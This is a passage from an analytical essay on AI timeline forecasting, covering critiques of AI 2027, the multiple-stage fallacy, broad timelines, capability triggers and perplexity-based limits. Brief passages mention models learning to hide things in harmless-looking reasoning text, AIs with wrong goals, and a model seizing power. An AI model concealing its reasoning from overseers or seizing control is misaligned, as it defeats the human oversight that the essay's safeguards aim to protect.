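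Some of Gyges's objections were mistaken. For example, Gyges took "50% faster" progress to mean a lead over OpenBrain's competitors, but the figure compares OpenBrain with the same company working without AI. Gyges admitted the error after a reader pointed it out. One of AI 2027's authors disagreed with most of the essay but agreed with another reader's related criticism that the later chapters feel too normal. The author thought the arrival of superintelligence would probably bring many shocks that the team couldn't include because nobody had imagined them yet.

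The blogger Taylor Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, made a similar complaint about the research supplements, which rely on a long chain of estimates, each of which adds uncertainty. One estimate is how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters gave a 15% chance of no time at all, 25% of two years and 60% of five years, for an average of three and a half years. Lunt asked why they chose five years and not one month or a thousand years, and found only intuition behind the number.

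Lifland replied that the forecasts did involve "a ton of guesswork" but were still some of the best available. He also told Lunt that AI 2027 was roughly at his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower. By his estimate, anyone who planned strictly around the scenario's schedule would probably be early.

Some safeguards built early, such as better protection against theft, would still be useful in 2032. But a monitoring tool designed for 2027's models might not work on later ones, and a campaign that used up its money and volunteers by the end of 2027 would have little left for the years that mattered.

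### What multiplying the steps gets wrong

A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if every event in it is likely. Suppose it has eight independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening as described. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. At 90% per step, it is about 43%.

This calculation is easy to misuse. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By the time Trump had done the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the remaining two, but prediction markets gave 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

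Yudkowsky argues that the probability of each step has to assume that all the earlier ones succeeded. A candidate who has passed four tests is stronger than he looked at the start, so his estimated chance of passing the fifth should rise. People find it hard to imagine how much a success would change their minds. They also forget that other routes may lead to the same result. And because they are reluctant to give any step a 95% chance, listing enough steps can make almost any event look impossible.

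The steps in an AI scenario depend on each other. If training methods produce an excellent programmer on schedule, that is a reason to expect them to work for research too. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and there is a 50% chance that current methods work well in general. If they do, each step has a 98% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 62% chance. The average chance per step is 80%, and the chance of all eight happening is about 44%. It would be only 17% if the steps were independent and each had an 80% chance.

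A forecaster can also get the date right without getting every step right, because early steps can offset late ones. If each of eight independent steps is as likely to be late as early, the chance that none is late is 1 in 256, but the total may still be about as likely to come in early as late. In practice, delays tend to be longer than gains, so the total would more often be late. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented their story as "one of many possible futures" and thought it plausible that the advances they fit into 2027 would happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

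Breaking a forecast into steps can still be useful. Jeff Kaufman, whose own forecast Yudkowsky had criticized, argues in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that it makes people think through each stage and helps them avoid underestimating how long a project will take. Businesses routinely do it to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post passed on a recollection from the Good Judgment Project that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

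*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which listing many routes to an event makes it look too likely. The AI 2027 team came close to this when it replied to the reader whose scenario had a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protests delaying AI. The team wrote that if each shock had a 30% chance, none would be likely enough to include in the story, but at least one would probably happen. That is right if the shocks are independent, since the chance of at least one is then 66%. But a war over Taiwan would very likely crash the market, so the true chance would be lower.

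Gyges's argument is therefore weak against the 2027 date, because AI could reach the predicted capabilities by then in many ways. It is much stronger against plans that depend on several details of one scenario. For example, a safeguard might be useful only if a single company leads the field, keeps its best models in-house and trains them to reason in neuralese. If each of those conditions has a 60% chance and they are independent, the safeguard has a 22% chance of being useful. A safeguard that requires only that companies use AI for research is much more likely to be useful.

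Writing several scenarios is one way to find such safeguards. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, described five futures, including some where AI's abilities level off, to help policy makers decide under deep uncertainty.

### When the date is right for the wrong reasons

A correct date could mislead people more than an incorrect one, because getting the date right makes the whole explanation look true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives a 10% chance that a scenario has the right mechanism, such as AI that speeds up AI research until progress explodes. If the mechanism is right, powerful AI has an 80% chance of arriving in the stated year. If it is wrong, the chance is still 20%, perhaps because companies build larger data centres or human researchers have a good idea.

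Among 1,000 scenarios like this, the mechanism would be right in 100, and 80 of those would also get the date right. The mechanism would be wrong in the other 900, but 180 of those would still get the date right. Of the 260 scenarios with correct dates, 80 would have the right mechanism. A correct date should therefore raise the observer's confidence in the mechanism from 10% to about 31%, but the mechanism would still probably be wrong.

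The result depends heavily on how likely powerful AI was to arrive that year by another route. If that chance was 5%, a correct date would raise the mechanism's probability to 64%. If it was 50%, the probability would rise only to 15%. This problem may soon matter in practice, since the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update reports that all its authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

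Neuralese shows why the explanation matters for safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the first AIs to automate research still do most of their reasoning in honest English, people will find it much easier to notice when an AI has the wrong goals, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In that case, safety teams should read the models' written reasoning and persuade companies not to train that reasoning to look nice, because the model might learn to hide things in harmless-looking text. If models reason in neuralese, the teams need tools that can interpret the numbers inside a model.

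The date could be the same in both futures. Researchers who treated a correct date as proof of the whole scenario might stop using written reasoning while it was still their best source of evidence. But some safeguards, such as protecting models from theft, make sense under almost any explanation of why the models became powerful.

### How to tell insight from luck

The best remedy is to check the scenario's predictions about events before the forecast date. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the scenario's mechanism is right and a 20% chance under rival explanations. If the event happens and the date later proves right, the 31% in the example above rises to 61%. A second event of the same kind would raise it to 84%, provided it isn't just a consequence of the first.

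A prediction helps decide between rival explanations only if it follows from some of them and not others. Gyges complained that many forecasts in AI 2027 describe things AI companies were already doing in early 2025, such as training models on computer-generated data, only with more money. Nearly everyone expected that to continue, so those forecasts don't help. Sceptics face the same problem. A commenter on *My AI Predictions for 2027* pointed out that even if AI 2027 is right about very fast progress, its concrete details are likely to be wrong. A sceptic who bets against those details will often win without understanding anything better.

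The AI 2027 team has made some more distinctive predictions. It expects an intelligence explosion so fast that a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability. By contrast, if growing data centres were the main cause of progress, companies that spent similar amounts should stay close together. The team also expects AI to master programming some months before it develops good judgement about which experiments to run. It predicts that neuralese will be in use by March 2027, while Lunt predicted that language models would still reason in text at the end of that year.

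The speed of AI progress is weaker evidence on its own. Lunt doubted the scenario mainly because of a belief that language models would plateau, and the trend has gone against that. FutureSearch, the forecasting company that contributed to the timelines supplement, reports that by April 2026 the METR time horizon was doubling every four months, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed five and a half. But more computing power or better ideas from human researchers could also make the trend steeper, so the faster doubling doesn't show that AI is driving its own progress. FutureSearch found "an unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and real events, but added that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many of its details were right.

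The most direct test of the mechanism would be to measure the progress multiplier, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on an article in Second Thoughts, one of AI 2027's authors said that the team can't observe this figure directly, so its estimate is "more of an educated guess". The team also revised its estimate of what the multiplier had been in April 2025, when the scenario begins, and that revision was the main reason the scenario scored so badly on this measure. The part of AI 2027 that matters most for choosing defences therefore has the weakest evidence, for or against.

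### Dropping slow projects for fast ones

A forecast can misdirect effort even if nobody believes its story, because people plan around its year. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for a halt to the development of the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. In her April 2025 essay "Enough about AI timelines", she wrote that she had seen people give up projects that had a chance of working but might not reach their peak until 2029. They then spent precious months looking for something faster, and what they found was usually worse. She thought this unsurprising, since otherwise they would have been doing it already.

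Elmore blamed the mistaken assumption that work matters only if it is finished before the median year. A project can do good while it is still under way, and by definition there is a 50% chance that the event comes after the median.

To see how this affects the choice, suppose powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving at the end of year two and a 50% chance at the end of year four, and that work done after it arrives is worthless. The figures below are units of useful work.

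| Project | Total if AI arrives after year two | Total if AI arrives after year four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow project that helps from the start | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Slow project that helps only once complete | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Quick replacement | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Both versions of the slow project do better on average, but someone who looks only at the first two years will choose the quick replacement. Elmore suspects that the replacement often does less good even in the short run.

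In the example, the quick replacement beats the slow project that helps from the start only if the chance of early arrival is above 83%, but the threshold falls to 56% if the slow project helps only once complete. Elmore's reasoning therefore works best for efforts such as building a movement or training people, where each year's work has some value. It is weaker for equipment to verify a treaty, which may be useless until it is ready. For that kind of project, a rise in the estimated chance of early arrival from 50% to 60% can be a good reason to switch.

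Elmore recommends timeline-robust plans, which are worth carrying out whether powerful AI comes early or late. She thinks a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Her main example is her own cause, an immediate pause, and campaigning for one depends less on dates than most safety work does. She still accepts that a good estimate can inform someone's work, and names AI 2027 as a tool for reaching the public. She bases her account of abandoned projects on what she has seen and gives no figures for how common they are.

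### Decisions that do depend on dates

Lunt agreed with Elmore that a later date shouldn't change what people do about AI safety. Lunt wrote that someone who learns a gunman will shoot them in 15 minutes instead of five won't behave very differently. But they might if the police were ten minutes away, and some safety work would likewise be ready in time only if the later date is right.

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, made this case in a reply to Elmore. He agreed that people plan too much around a median year and should consider the whole distribution, but disagreed that the field already knows enough about timing. He argued that what matters is when people will make the most important decisions about building transformative AI, and that narrowing this down would help with several choices.

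Political strategy depends on how many of the key decisions about AI the current US administration will make. Levin thought this should matter to PauseAI as well. The choice between publicity and research or training also depends on timing, since publicity in 2025 is less useful if decision makers will have forgotten it by the time they act. Students have to weigh graduate school against being absent at the crucial moment, and philanthropists have to decide whether to spend now or save. Technical research on today's models is more useful if the models that transform the world resemble them.

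Levin's examples are convincing, but most of them require only a rough forecast. A student deciding whether to start a six-year doctorate wants to know whether the important decisions are likely to come within three years or after ten. If a forecaster's median moves from early 2029 to late 2028, the student has little reason to reconsider. Elmore's complaint was mainly about people who react to every such change, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

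They still disagree about who needs convincing. Elmore thinks there is already more than enough evidence to show the public, and that politicians will listen once ordinary people are worried. In her view, forecasts cause panic and let people quibble over a number instead of facing the danger. Levin answered that most people, including many who may make the important decisions, don't yet expect dramatic AI within the decade, and that careful forecasts have already drawn governments' attention to the possibility. He thought a specific forecast could also help people who have a vague sense that disaster is inevitable and nothing can be done. Forecasting models sometimes produce later dates than the rumours at AI companies and Bay Area parties.

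### Does forecasting take people and money from engineering?

Elmore's and Gyges's criticisms matter most if the time spent on forecasts would otherwise go into safeguards. Levin thought that, to the extent that talent, money and attention can move from timeline models to other work, perhaps more of them should, but he wasn't sure.

AI 2027 itself took little labor to produce. Five people worked on it for a little over a year, or five to six person-years even if all of them had worked full-time. Alexander was a volunteer and Dean was still a student. The tabletop exercises took between 800 and 1,400 hours of the players' time altogether, less than one person's working year.

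Some of those people could have done technical work. Larsen had been a safety researcher at MIRI, and Lifland had studied AI robustness, or how reliably models handle unfamiliar or hostile inputs. But a good forecaster isn't necessarily a good engineer, and a writer like Alexander would probably not have built a monitoring system if he hadn't worked on the scenario. Money is easier to redirect than people, because a donor can fund either kind of work.

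Readers may together have spent more time on the scenario than its authors did. If 1,000 safety researchers each spent 20 hours reading it, its supplements and the arguments about them, the total would be 20,000 hours, or about eleven person-years. Elmore's complaint was closer to this, since she wrote that the people she had in mind would have done better to know about 90% less of the timelines debate.

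However, a popular forecast can also bring new people into AI safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported almost a million visitors to their website in the first few weeks. If one visitor in 20,000 had gone on to work in AI safety, the field would have gained nearly 50 people, far more than the number who wrote the scenario. Nobody has counted how many did. Forecasting can also show engineers what to build, as it did with the inspection technology in AI 2040.

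## The case for ranges and capability triggers instead of dates

Some people favor a middle position between publishing a headline year and giving up on forecasts. They want forecasters to publish a range of years, and they want plans that make sense across the whole range. For safeguards that need a starting point, many of them would use a measured level of AI ability instead of a date.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

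Toby Ord makes the case for ranges in *Broad Timelines*, his essay for Forethought. He thinks the debate is usually framed as a choice between short and long timelines, when there isn't enough evidence to choose.

Well-informed people from several fields have disagreed about the date for years. A forecaster who holds a narrow range has to believe that peers who disagree are very unlikely to have the clearer view, but an equal who disagrees has the clearer view about half the time. Most of those peers are also unsure. Ord looked at a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

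His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He uses the term for AI that would be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing such a range. An official may hear that experts are unsure and choose whichever date suits them. Ord compares this official to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Other people may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord expects it to clear only once the events have begun, when there is little time for anything except crude responses.

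He recommends a mixture of bets on early and late arrival. He thinks some people should hedge against early arrival by working on it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this. Professionals who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than only hedging against it, though he isn't sure, since it is hard to see all their work.

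If AI doesn't arrive until 2035, the United States will have had at least one new president by then, other companies may lead the field, and China may have used 13 years of American export controls to build its own chip industry. Plans that depend on today's companies and officials would be worth less, while slow projects such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book would be worth more.

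Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the dangers facing humanity. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. The book would therefore keep 80% of its value, a much smaller loss than he had assumed. On the other hand, AI safety has fewer people now than it probably will later, so direct work today counts for more. Taking both into account, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still their best option about half the time.

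His evidence that slow projects can succeed is thin. He cites Giving What We Can, a charity pledge he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and the field of AI governance, which hardly existed ten years ago. He picked both after they had succeeded, and he doesn't say how many slow projects failed.

### A quick project and a slow one

Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert AI shows the danger of planning for a single date. He gives a 28% chance that it arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. On those odds, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

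Suppose a donor can fund either a quick project that helps immediately, such as briefing current officials, or a slow one that helps only once it is complete, such as training a new group of researchers. Suppose also that neither has any value once AI arrives. The slow project then has to do more good if completed, to make up for the chance that AI arrives first.

| The slow project is complete in | Chance that AI arrives later than that | Value it needs, compared with the quick project |
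|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 times |
| January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 times |
| January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 times |

Ord says people's best option is often several times better than their second best. On these figures, many projects that finish in 2029 would therefore be worth starting, as would some that finish in 2033. The quick project may also lose value if AI comes late, because the officials will have left.

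How much more a slower project must be worth than a quick one depends on the forecast. Under the AI Futures Project's November 2026 estimate of a 35–65% chance before 2028, a project that finishes at the start of 2028 already needs to be worth 1.5 to 2.9 times as much as the quick one.

A field can split its people between projects. Suppose 100 people can do either quick work, which helps only if AI arrives by January 2029, or slow work, which helps only if it arrives later, and that each doubling of the number on either side adds the same benefit. The best split then matches Kokotajlo's probabilities, with 28 people on quick work and 72 on slow work. If preparing for early arrival matters twice as much, because the world will be less ready, the best split is 44 to 56, which is a hedge in Ord's sense. Putting 90 people on quick work would make sense only if preparing for early arrival mattered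 about 23 times as much, and a field that did this would be betting on a date, even if nobody had decided to.

### What a review of the methods found

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, came to similar advice by looking at how forecasters work. RAND, an American research organisation, published their review in April. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers checked and revised it.)

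They found the forecasting methods immature. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived. Few teams build forecasting models, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce the influential ones. The tests forecasters use to track progress also quickly become too easy to distinguish the best models. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, when it came out in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and leading models now score so close together that the exam barely separates them.

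Different definitions cause much of the apparent disagreement among forecasts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two events sound nearly the same. Forecasters also mix up the year a capability first exists, the year businesses use it widely and the year it changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

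This weakens Ord's appeal to expert disagreement, since wording accounts for part of the width of a range that pools such answers. But some disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

They also rated how robust various signals are, meaning how consistent and independent the evidence for each is. They rated growth in computing power, investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates "High", and predictions of specific years "Low". A planner can therefore take the shift seriously without relying on any single forecast.

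They advise seeking a strategy that is flexible (able to pursue different objectives as circumstances change), adaptive (able to respond to unexpected developments) and robust (able to withstand shocks). They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems and set up forums for international coordination, all of which would be useful in 2030 or 2050. Holly Elmore's timeline-robust plans follow the same principle.

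Sarma and colleagues acknowledge in their review that many of these preparations won't be ready in time if AGI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI companies expect. They conclude that governments should start at once and prioritize whatever they can do quickly. That is sensible, but the urgency depends on a date, and the plan was supposed to work without one.

### Five futures without a timetable

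The British government's science office, GO-Science, tried another way of avoiding dates. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five possible states of the world in 2030. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and built the scenarios around five uncertainties: what AI can do, who controls and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each uncertainty. The table gives three of the scores.

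| Scenario | What happens | Capability | Access | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Anyone can use very capable open models, and misuse and accidents do serious harm | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms control capable but narrow systems that begin to replace workers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many groups run moderately capable systems, some of them for malicious purposes | 3 | 5 | 2 |
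| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very capable systems spread through the economy, and one may be too general to test fully | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI Disappoints | AI improves more slowly than many expected, and investors look elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The scenarios share an end year, but GO-Science's summaries give no dates for the events before then and no probabilities. GO-Science wrote, "They are not predictions". It left new government policies out of the scenarios so that officials could add a policy to each one and see how it performed.

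For example, a law that licenses a handful of large developers might work well in the "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scenario, where a few companies control the best systems, but it would do much less in the "Wild West" scenario, where many groups run their own. GO-Science similarly concluded that if highly capable open models appear, laws may have to cover anyone who develops or uses them. It also suggested choosing a future the country wants and working backwards to what would have to happen first.

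The exercise helps officials find policies that would fail in some plausible world, and they can do it without believing any of the scenarios. But nobody can learn much from its mistakes. The AI Disappoints scenario was out of date well before the end of 2026, and because GO-Science never said how likely it was, readers can't tell whether including it was an error or reasonable caution.

### Triggers that depend on ability

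A capability trigger is a measured level of AI ability that, once a model reaches it, requires a safeguard agreed on beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist turned AI policy researcher, described the general form in 2024 as an "if-then commitment". If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that customers can't easily get that help from it.

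Companies had already begun to write policies of this kind. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. In each, the company names a dangerous ability, decides which test results would show that a model has it, tests its models, and lists the safeguards such a model requires. The abilities are specific, for example in biology or hacking, so the company can act without first deciding whether the model counts as AGI. Anthropic also set a threshold for the ability to carry out AI research autonomously.

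The main attraction of a trigger is that people who disagree about dates can support it. Someone who expects very powerful AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can sign the same commitment, and the one who expects it later should think the commitment requires little for now.

Sarma and colleagues would extend the idea to governments, with different triggers for different policies. Governments should base security measures on what models can do in tests, even before release. They can base help for workers on measured effects on jobs and wages, provided they have already built the necessary benefit and training systems. Two developments should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

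### OpenAI's proposed limit and Kaplan's reply

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a trigger that several companies could use.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To calculate its loss, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the piece that actually came next, and average this over a long text that the model hasn't seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is lower for better models. If a model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were picking at random from eight options.

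Pachocki published OpenAI's scores as a first step. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

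Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improved. To pass each limit, a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment on the statement also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

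That is too harsh for an opening proposal, since other companies could help fill in the missing parts. But the proposal isn't a capability trigger until they do.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve too and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. It doesn't measure what the model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

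*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. Kaplan also worried that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

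Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), two of whom co-wrote AI 2027, had raised related problems two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They showed how easily a company could cheat. Suppose it built a highly capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, and it would pass whatever the limit was. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. The three also thought that existing pretrained models might already be good enough for companies to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone.

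They supported the limit anyway, as long as a reasonable third party enforced it. They reasoned that companies could amend a weak standard later and that even a temporary delay would give more time. They would also prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods, so that companies don't accumulate unused improvements and leap ahead once the limit loosens. They cited their own timelines update as one reason to slow down now, so they see a dated forecast as compatible with a capability limit, using the forecast to explain the urgency of the policy.

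Other measurements may work better. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. The first measurement is close to the progress multiplier, the figure in AI 2027 that outsiders couldn't observe, but it isn't the same. Sarma and colleagues caution that companies may need increasing automation just to keep up their present pace, so a rising share of AI-performed research doesn't prove that progress is speeding up.

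### Resilience, and what the two camps agreed on

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want policies that don't depend on a date, although they expect much slower change than AI 2027 predicts. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in the same month as AI 2027, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to a new technology however quickly it improves.

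They doubt that anyone can give well-founded probabilities for AI catastrophes, so they don't want policy to rest on such figures. They recommend building resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Governments would protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts and require companies to report incidents. Governments would also strengthen defences where attacks land. For example, an email filter that catches fraudulent messages is useful whichever model wrote them.

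Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme is less neutral than it first looks, because part of it depends on their view of the future. They oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies because they think this creates single points of failure and makes society more fragile. That argument is strong if AI remains a tool that people can control, but if a model could seize power by itself, spreading it widely could be disastrous.

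In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay with several of AI 2027's authors about their shared views. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, which would not be normal if it came soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. Both sides supported transparency, audits and more government expertise, and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company.

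They didn't settle when strong AGI would come, and they didn't need to for these measures. Their agreement is good evidence that people with very different timelines can support the same policies. But most of these measures require fairly small sacrifices. An international agreement to slow AI development, like the one in AI 2040, would require far larger ones, and whether those seem worthwhile depends heavily on when people expect strong AGI.

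### Whether anyone can prove a wide range wrong

Ord's range of 3 to 100 years is so wide that almost any outcome fits inside it. A forecaster who publishes such a range risks much less embarrassment than one who names a year, and Ord worries about what happens to the field when a named year passes. Defenders of dated forecasts can fairly reply that the field learns little from a prediction that is so unlikely to be wrong.

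Observers can still test a wide range against a narrower one. Ord's forecast implies a chance of less than 10% that transformative AI will arrive before 2028, whereas forecasters at the AI Futures Project give top-expert AI a 35–65% chance of arriving by then. If the two milestones are close enough to compare, arrival by then would favour the AI Futures Project by at least 3.5 to 1, and its most confident forecaster by more than 6.5 to 1. If nothing arrives by then, that would favour Ord by only between 1.4 to 1 and 2.8 to 1. Neither result would be decisive, so people who publish wide ranges should add some short-range predictions that others can score.

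A range must also change when new evidence comes in. Ord wrote before the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026. Someone who still quotes 2038 without checking for new evidence is treating a wide range as a fixed date.

### Crossing a threshold before anyone measures it

Triggers fail if a model passes them between tests, and this has become more likely. METR analysed the figures that Pachocki had published, which cover 13 models. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. An improvement that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks. A company that once tested its models every six months would have to test them nearly every month to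 see as little change between one test and the next. (OpenAI measured all this on its own code, so the figure may be different for other kinds of text.)

Companies can leave a margin for error. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people make weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But a margin costs money, and a company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to shrink it.

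People may also do nothing when AI crosses a threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because the right threshold is hard to choose in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. They would instead use indicators to prompt a fresh assessment.

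A trigger that only requires a reassessment loses much of its appeal. Officials who have promised only to reassess can find reasons not to act, much as Tetlock's experts found reasons not to change their minds. For the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, an automatic safeguard that sometimes starts too early seems better than a reassessment that ends without a decision. For employment policy, where mistakes are easier to reverse, a reassessment is probably enough.

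### How early to start still depends on a rough date

Some safeguards take so long to build that the capability trigger for starting work on them has to be far below the dangerous level. How far below depends on how fast AI is improving.

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches six months of work, and that a government sets its trigger at an eighth of that, or about three weeks. The horizon then doubles three times between the trigger and the danger. At the rate FutureSearch reported in April 2026, one doubling every four months, the government gets a year's warning. If the horizon starts to double every two months, the warning shrinks to six months. A safeguard that takes two years to build would need a trigger at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, or about two days of work, even at the slower rate. Today's AI may already have passed that level, in which case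 the government would need to start building the safeguard now.

Whoever sets the trigger is therefore making a forecast, even if the policy names no year. The forecast can be rough. A government that needs two years to build a safeguard has to know whether the danger is likely to come within about two years, but gains little from knowing whether the median forecast is 2038 or 2045.

Sarma and colleagues go further, arguing that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 has limited practical consequence. That is true for a government deciding whether to take AGI seriously. But those three years determine whether an inspection system that needs two years of work, and that nobody has begun to build, will exist in time.

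## Has public scoring made AI forecasts better?

Even a rough date is useful only if it is better than a guess. Defenders of dated forecasts say that publishing them improves them, because critics find mistakes and authors learn from the results. AI 2027 is the best test of that claim so far. An outsider has reviewed the code behind its dates, and its authors have graded its early predictions and moved their own dates both later and earlier.

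### Faults in the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the supplement that forecast the superhuman coder. Titotal had read the roughly 300-line program behind the forecast and had corresponded with Lifland, who checked the critique for factual errors before it was published.

The criticism focused mainly on the accelerating trend, in which the time horizon becomes infinite by December 2028. The formula gives no sensible answer for any later date; when titotal calculated the time horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number. Titotal conceded that such a curve can still work as an approximation over a short period, but the supplement gave few reasons for choosing this one. It also treated the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time as certain, although few other figures affected the result as much.

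The model added a second acceleration to every curve, including the supposedly steady one, to allow for AI speeding up AI research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards in time as a check, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

The forecasters preferred their second model, which started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks written by METR. In the supplement, a curve fitted to AI scores on these tasks projected that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. Instead of the curve, the simulation used a date range that each forecaster had entered by hand: August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic, and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. Lifland said the curve had informed these ranges. At first, titotal called the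 write-up false on this point, then withdrew the charge after finding the ranges in a table in the supplement, but still thought most readers would get the wrong impression.

A broader objection was that no one could tell from the data which curve was right. METR had published 11 data points, and the forecasters' models had at least nine adjustable parameters. To show this, titotal fitted two simpler curves that matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months.

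Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several of the mistakes, promised to correct the write-up and paid titotal $500. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility and thought their forecast was, unfortunately, the best in the world. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their median much, then edited the reply to say it might. Another commenter asked which models people should use if none met titotal's standard. Titotal had recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, which is close to Elmore's advice.

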